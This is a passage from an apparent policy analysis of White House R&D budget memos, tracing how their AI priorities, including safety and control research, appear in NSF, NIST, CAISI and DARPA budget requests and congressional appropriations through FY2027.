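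There is better evidence that the work continued under other policies. In June 2026, a month before the memo, NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge, a joint programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. In its guide to the programme, DARPA quotes the Action Plan's instruction word for word and promises an update every six months. The administration had also asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million for FY2027, partly to evaluate AI systems. The House Science Committee noted that OSTP still oversees the Action Plan. Kratsios cited the plan as a "blueprint" in his written testimony to the committee on 22 July, the day after the memo came out (Kratsios, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science*, 2026).

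However, the FY2028 memo never mentions the Action Plan, and an official who prepared a budget from that memo alone would have no reason to think of safety. In 2019 Vought and Droegemeier had at least referred agencies to a research plan that included it. AI Forge is also narrower than the FY2027 request, because it concentrates on national security, and it is still at an early stage. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, an undated page on the program's online forum, lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

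The idea that this is a job for industry fits poorly with the memo's own rule, although it fits the remark about abundant private capital, and AI companies do carry out some safety research. Because companies invest so much in AI, Kratsios and Vought told agencies to prioritise work that "industry is unlikely to pursue on its own". DARPA's guide puts the problems in AI Forge in that category, calling them "underfunded and under-explored" because they offer no immediate commercial payoff. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, said in the DARPA announcement that such research needs both massive scale and deep, mission-driven work, which are hard to combine in a company or a university alone.

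DARPA was writing about military and intelligence needs, so its judgement may not apply to all safety research. Companies have good commercial reasons to stop their chatbots from misbehaving in front of customers, but less reason to publish methods that competitors could use or to study failures that would only matter in a military system. Under the memo's rule, at least that work should qualify for federal money.

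The companion report supports the same conclusion. Kratsios wrote that academics do foundational work on new algorithms that companies "have less incentive to pursue", and warned that basic AI research would wither unless universities could use the most powerful computers and models. This is an argument for public funding of AI research even in fields where companies spend heavily, though he did not apply it to safety.

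The report does touch on safety in a few places. Kratsios suggested that maps of animal brains could help researchers build more robust AI, modelled on natural circuits that "keep impulses in check". Near the end he imagined trillions of AI agents running experiments, and called for institutions that let people "steer what we cannot fully predict". His practical proposals, though, are about verifying scientific results. He wanted automated systems that rerun an analysis and compare the output with the published claim. Such a system could catch a false finding by an AI scientist, but it would not show whether people could stop that AI from running a dangerous experiment.

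Kratsios did not mention research on controlling AI in his written testimony either. He called the Genesis Mission the "crown jewel of American AI for science" and said its challenges would test new methods and so "advance the capabilities of American AI itself".

Critics raised other concerns about the report. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Eos, a science news magazine, that in the context of the administration's other actions, the report was about weakening scientific independence and empowering political appointees. Tech Policy Press objected that Kratsios published it under his name alone, without the committee papers that had let readers trace the ideas in Vannevar Bush's 1945 report on American science. In City Journal, a director at the Foundation for American Innovation, who disclosed that Kratsios had once sat on the foundation's board, warned that AI could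 rapidly produce fake but convincing papers. Kratsios shares that worry, which is the main reason for his interest in verification.

The evidence therefore favours the second explanation, that safety research remained government policy but lost its place in the budget guidance. This matters most for the agencies outside AI Forge that the memo urges to build autonomous laboratories. DARPA's guide treats containing such systems as an unsolved problem, and asks for secure enclosures to limit what an AI scientist could do if it showed "rogue behavior". The FY2028 memo asks agencies to fund AI that runs its own experiments without also asking for research on how to control it, whereas in 2012 the Obama memo asked them to fund nanotechnology and the study of its hazards together.

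## What the memos changed in budget requests and spending

A memo's influence would show most clearly in agencies' submissions to OMB, but these are normally confidential. Outsiders see only the later stages: the president's request, the appropriations laws and the figures agencies publish about their own spending.

### What agencies must report back

For FY2017, Holdren told agencies to label the relevant sections of their submissions. For FY2024, Young and Nelson asked agencies to "note when they address these priorities" and to summarise how they had consulted one another. They also promised to highlight the resulting investments in the published budget's *Analytical Perspectives* volume, which gave the public some view of the outcome. The FY2025 addendum was the strictest, because it required agencies to attach funding amounts to priorities.

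For FY2028, Kratsios and Vought asked each agency to report what percentage of its R&D money goes to each type of work, such as basic research, applied research and development. Each agency must also name the programmes through which it will shift towards earlier-stage work, and say what it proposes to do on AI for science. The balance between research and development matters most at the Pentagon. According to OSTP's *Quadrennial Science and Technology Review Report* (2024), the government spent $97 billion on research and $98 billion on development in FY2023, and $84.7 billion of the development money was for defence. OMB can use the percentages to see whether an agency is moving towards basic science, but not how much it spends on AI, because AI spending can fall into any of the categories.

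Kratsios and Vought added a requirement that every agency with at least $3 billion in R&D funding for FY2026 file an action plan within 90 days, by 19 October 2026. Based on OSTP's FY2023 figures, this probably applies to at least the Departments of Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services, along with NASA and NSF.

These plans cover the memo's "priority practices", such as longer grants, prizes, new ways of reviewing proposals and research on which funding methods work. They have little to do with AI. Kratsios and Vought explicitly kept budget matters out of them, so an agency's plans for AI belong in its ordinary, confidential budget submission.

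No agency appears to have published its action plan by early December 2026. NSF came closest with *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), a 10 September public letter to researchers. In it, Brian Stone, who was running the agency, called NSF's direction "consistent with" the FY2028 memo and promised longer awards, quick small grants and "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer champion a proposal that a panel might reject.

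The letter shows a memo's influence more clearly than any other agency document. Kratsios and Vought had argued that such methods would attract better reviewers by "empowering them to exercise independent scientific judgment", and Stone used the same words. NSF may also have influenced the memo, which presents NSF's X-Labs, a programme for independent research teams, as a model for other agencies. NSF had announced X-Labs in May, two months before the memo.

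### The pledge to double AI research

The first Trump administration made the only numerical promise about AI funding that outsiders can check. In February 2020, with its FY2021 budget request, it pledged to double non-defence research funding for AI and quantum information science by FY2022. AI funding would rise from $973 million to nearly $2 billion, and quantum funding from $435 million to about $860 million.

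The AI baseline, taken from the yearly NITRD report, was the amount the administration had requested for FY2020, not the amount Congress had provided. That made the pledge easier to keep, since Congress tended to give the research agencies more than Trump requested.

The FY2021 request came to about $1.5 billion for non-defence AI research. OSTP's fact sheet on the request listed these amounts:

- more than $830 million at NSF, an increase of over 70 percent on the previous request;
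- $125 million at the Department of Energy's Office of Science, up by $54 million;
- $100 million for AI in agriculture, through the Department of Agriculture's research grants;
- $50 million at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for new work on chronic diseases.

The same request would have cut NSF's total budget by about 6 percent, so the agency would have had to shrink other science programmes to pay for AI. The memos had called for this kind of trade, but Congress rejected it and raised NSF's total slightly.

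Stanford University's AI Index, which draws on the NITRD reports, put non-defence AI research at about $1.5 billion in FY2021 and $1.7 billion in FY2022. By that measure, funding grew by about three-quarters from the baseline but did not double. Biden requested about $1.7 billion for FY2022, so no single administration was responsible for the growth or the shortfall.

Whether the government met its target also depends on what counts as AI research. NITRD has a category for AI, but agencies also report AI work under other headings, such as robotics. Including more of this work raises the total, and could raise it enough to meet the target. Agencies also decide for themselves how to classify a project. When a White House makes AI a priority, a programme manager has good reason to describe a medical imaging project as AI research, which raises the reported total without any change in the research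 itself. The pledge came only a few months after NITRD first published a figure for non-defence AI research, so agencies were still working out how to count it.

### The FY2025 memo and a budget that didn't grow

In the March 2024 budget request, which followed Biden's last memo, NSF asked for about $729 million for AI research out of a total of $10.2 billion. It also requested $30 million for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academic researchers access to computers, data and models they could not otherwise afford.

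The administration requested an increase of $47.7 million at NIST for the new US AI Safety Institute, which was to test advanced AI models and develop ways to measure their risks. This request most closely matched the memo's concern with AI's risks, and of all the budget lines connected with these memos, it comes closest to being AI safety funding.

The memo probably did not lead to the AI safety institute. It did not mention NIST's AI work or any such institute. Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave NIST specific tasks on AI safety, and the administration announced the institute within days.

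Congress provided hardly any of the increases. Spending caps had already held back research in FY2024. OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, complained in the 2024 review that they affected "the full breadth" of agencies that support research. In March 2025, Congress adopted a full-year stopgap for FY2025 instead of ordinary appropriations bills. It gave NSF $9.06 billion, the same as the year before and $1.1 billion less than Biden had requested.

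A stopgap like this also makes AI spending harder to track. Congress usually gives directions on individual programmes in a statement attached to the bill, but the FY2025 law had none. NSF had to set its AI spending in an internal plan, and by then Trump had taken office.

The safety institute never got its increase. The second Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Figures from the House Science Committee imply that its FY2026 budget was still about $11 million.

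### AI in the FY2027 request

The budget request that followed the FY2027 memo went to Congress in April 2026 and proposed cutting non-defence spending by 10 percent. AI and quantum science did better than most research, but neither was fully protected.

The table gives the main figures for NIST and NSF, in millions of dollars, from the House Science Committee's briefing. The FY2026 amounts for CAISI, quantum science and biotechnology are calculated by subtraction.

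| Budget item | FY2026 | FY2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST: AI | 56.0 | 73.0 | +17.0 |
| CAISI (part of NIST's AI total) | about 11 | 27 | about +16 |
| NIST: quantum science | 90.0 | 62.0 | −28.0 |
| NIST: biotechnology | 57.0 | 38.0 | −19.0 |
| NIST: total | 1,847.1 | 853.9 | −993.2 |
| NSF: total | 8,750.0 | 3,963.2 | −4,786.8 |

About $663 million of the drop in NIST's total comes from the end of one-time projects that members of Congress had added for FY2026. Without those projects, the cut shrinks to about 28 percent. AI was the only one of NIST's three emerging technologies to gain funding. Quantum science lost almost a third of its money at the agency, although the memo had listed it alongside AI.

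The administration asked for $655.2 million for AI and $231.2 million for quantum science at NSF. Both amounts are lower than in NSF's FY2025 plan, the latest year available for comparison. AI's share of NSF's budget would still rise, to about 17 percent, because the total would be much smaller. Cuts elsewhere at the agency would also affect AI researchers, because AI depends on mathematics, statistics and other fields that would have to compete for the remaining money. NSF expected to fund only 7 percent of the proposals it received, down from 18 percent.

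### Looking for the safety research

The FY2027 memo called for research on the interpretability, controllability and steerability of AI systems. The committee's briefing on the NSF and NIST requests has no separate line for any of these. The requests could still include money for them, because NSF reports its AI research as a single sum, which would include grants to study how language models work internally. Outsiders cannot tell from that sum whether such grants went up or down after the memo.

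The increase for CAISI comes closest to matching the memo's requests. About $11 million of it would pay for evaluating the capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats of American and foreign AI systems, which fits the memo's requests for AI security research and better evaluation methods. Another $5 million would go to research on frontier models and published evaluations of them, only part of which is safety work in the usual sense. Its stated purpose is to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

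NIST justified the CAISI increase by citing the AI Action Plan, so its officials did not need the R&D memo to know that the White House wanted more AI testing. The proposed CAISI budget of $27 million is also modest, since it is more than double the current budget but less than the $47.7 million that Biden wanted to add for CAISI's predecessor.

### Where the FY2027 money stands

Congress has not yet decided on these requests. The House Appropriations Committee's bill covering NSF and NIST, *H.R. 8845* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), came out on 15 May. Its total is $77.3 billion, only $670 million less than the year before, according to the committee majority's summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. The administration proposed cutting NSF alone by seven times that amount, so the committee is unlikely to have accepted the NSF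 cut in full. The bill is much closer to the administration's request for NIST, at $4 million less, according to the committee's Democrats.

With the elections approaching, Congress passed a stopgap funding bill unusually early. The House approved it on 1 September (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026), and Trump signed it the next day. It funds agencies at FY2026 rates until 11 December and generally bars them from starting new programmes (Nonprofit Brief, *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants*, 2026).

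At the end of November, all twelve regular spending bills were still unfinished. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, thought another stopgap the most likely outcome. The White House had reportedly suggested one lasting until 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February. If Congress does extend current spending rates, NSF will keep its larger budget for now despite the administration's planned cuts, and CAISI, an administration priority, will have to wait for its increase.

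An appropriation doesn't guarantee that the money reaches researchers. At a House hearing in July 2026, members asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants and large gaps between planned and actual spending, and he said he was not aware of the details (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). In *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation wants Congress to add language that would make it harder for the administration to delay or redirect research funds. That language was still under negotiation.

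### Did the memos cause any of this?

On AI, the budget requests usually match the memos' priorities. This is weak evidence that the memos influence the requests, because the same White House writes both. If a president wants more AI research, his staff will put it in both documents, so they would agree even if no agency had read the memo.

There was no memo for FY2026, which allows a rough test of whether the memos affected budget requests. That year's request proposed cutting NSF by more than half but keeping its AI and quantum research at about current levels. There was a memo for FY2027, and the request for NSF was much the same. This suggests that AI would have been a budget priority even without the memos. However, this is only one comparison, and agencies preparing the FY2026 request had plenty of other signs that the new administration cared about AI.

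The timing suggests that the memos did not cause some of the spending that matches their priorities. The FY2027 memo asked for structured scientific datasets for training AI models, but Congress had given the Department of Energy $150 million for that purpose in July 2025, more than two months before the memo. In July 2026, the White House announced $5 billion for AI in science one day after the FY2028 memo, and officials could hardly have assembled the funding in response to the memo in that time. Kratsios told the House committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. He also confirmed that total research funding would fall in 2027, so the announcement was at least partly about moving money towards AI.

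The same caution applies to the science summit of 8 October 2026, where the administration announced initiatives worth $6 billion. They included experiments with research funding and peer review, which the memo had called for. They also included $2.4 billion in computing credits and AI tools from eleven companies, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct 12, 2026* (2026). Those pledges suggest that the companies are interested in AI for science, but they aren't federal spending.

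Late memos, such as the FY2027 edition, have even less chance of shaping what agencies propose. OMB could still have used that edition to decide which proposals to cut or keep, and agencies could have used it to defend their proposals. The memos may matter most at this stage.

Budget requests have not always matched the memos' priorities. When the FY2019 memo appeared in August 2017, Eddie Bernice Johnson, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, told Eos that its "laudable" goals were "not reflected in the President's actual FY 2018 budget proposal". The memo listed health and energy as priorities, but the proposal would have cut biomedical research by 20 percent and abolished the Energy Department's agency for high-risk energy research. The Eos article included no response from the White House.

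Johnson's comparison was a little unfair, since the memo guided the following year's request, not the FY2018 one. But Michael Henry of AIP pointed out in the same article that the memo did not mention NASA or space science, even though the administration had largely spared NASA from the cuts. As a guide to what the White House would protect, the memo therefore omitted a major item.

Congress further weakens the connection between the memos and spending. The administration proposed less R&D funding for four of the five largest research agencies in its FY2026 request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. Congress then gave NSF $8.75 billion, a cut of 3 percent, and raised funding for the Energy Department's Office of Science by 2 percent, according to Science Societies, which publishes for agronomists and soil scientists.

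Some observers expect the FY2028 memo to have more effect than earlier ones. *Tentative agreement on how science should be supported?* (Clancy 2026) endorses the view that the memo can compel action because OMB has authority over spending. NSF's letter is evidence for this view on matters such as peer review, which an agency can change without asking Congress for money. AI research is harder to change this way because new computers, datasets and laboratories need funding. The president's FY2028 request, due in early 2027, should give the first public sign of how agencies handled the instruction to support the Genesis Mission.
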